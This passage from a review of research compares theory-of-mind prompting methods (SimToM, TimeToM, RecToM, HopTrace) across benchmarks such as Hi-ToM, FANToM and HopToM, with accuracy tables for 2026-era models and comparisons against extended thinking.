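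The distilled model's responses to Hi-ToM had been close to the 8,192-token cap, so the method may have helped partly by getting the model to finish. Du and colleagues also tested inserting the description after other trigger words. Accuracy on Hi-ToM was 72.7% with words such as "wait" and 74.0% with words such as "however", compared with 76.7% with the confusion words, so the choice of moment mattered somewhat. They didn't try inserting a sentence with no information about the story, so we can't tell how much the description itself contributed.

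Stronger models barely needed the method on the older benchmarks. Without help, GPT-5 scored 98.3% on ToMi and 96.0% on Hi-ToM, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.3% and 96.7%. They had more room to improve on ExploreToM, where GPT-5 scored 93.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.7%.

### Results on models from 2026

Filtering prompts still helped some models released in the first half of 2026. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared them on 400 Hi-ToM questions and 324 FANToM questions, scoring each question separately.

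| Method | Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Hi-ToM | 77.8% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| SimToM | Hi-ToM | 89.8% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 83.8% |
| TimeToM | Hi-ToM | 90.3% | 87.8% | 85.3% | 70.3% |
| RecToM | Hi-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Chain of thought | FANToM | 88.0% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 68.8% |
| SimToM | FANToM | 93.2% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 75.3% |
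| TimeToM | FANToM | 92.3% | 82.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| RecToM | FANToM | 97.5% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

SimToM raised GPT-5.4's score on Hi-ToM by 12 points but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.5. It helped all four models on FANToM and none of them on BigToM, where GPT-5.4 scored 99% with or without it. With chain of thought, GPT-5.4 averaged only about 600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, whereas GPT-5 had used nearly 1,800 when it scored 96% without help. SimToM may therefore have made up for reasoning that GPT-5.4 could have done itself if it had reasoned for longer.

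RecToM, the researchers' own method, combines filtering with tracking. It records the state of the world after each event, then, like Decompose-ToM, builds each character's view from the previous character's. It keeps each character's last belief about anything that character missed. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on Hi-ToM with the full method and 93% without the recorded states. It also scored 100% when it updated the states itself instead of a program doing so, which shows it could track them as long as the method told it what to record.

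These near-perfect scores didn't carry over to stories with less regular rules about who sees what. On HopToM, You and colleagues found that RecToM averaged 54.9% and chain of thought 55.2%. RecToM relies on rules about what characters can observe. Its designers wrote those rules for each benchmark, and You and colleagues had to adapt its prompts for HopToM.

Their experiment is also the best evidence on models from the second half of 2026, because it includes GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows accuracy on all 1,800 HopToM questions without extended thinking.

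| Model | Chain of thought | SimToM | HopTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.4% | 57.6% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.1% | 59.2% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 40.8% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6% | 40.7% | 72.3% |

SimToM barely changed the scores of the two newest models and lowered those of the other two. On the 500 questions that need a separate event for every person in the chain, TimeToM raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 58.0% to 65.0% but lowered Claude Opus 5.5's from 59.6% to 53.8%.

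Extended thinking helped far more than either prompt. When the four models answered HopToM's hardest questions directly, they averaged 20.0% on fourth-order beliefs and 21.9% on fifth-order ones. With thinking turned on, they averaged 60.5% and 57.9%. Adding HopTrace raised these averages to 83.2% and 85.8%, so a record of who had access to what still helped models that were already reasoning at length.

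HopTrace combines a prompt with a program that looks up the answers, though. Without extended thinking, the two newest models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did nearly as well when they applied the lookup rules themselves, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 34.4% and 29.2%. You and colleagues didn't run SimToM or TimeToM with extended thinking, so their results don't show whether an ordinary filtering prompt helps a current model that is already using it.

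A model can answer every question about characters' beliefs correctly, leaving nothing for a prompt to improve, and still fail to use those beliefs well. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), Claude correctly identified the beliefs of all 455 characters in 91 stories. When it had to plan directly for the same characters, only 309 of its 455 proposals were optimal.
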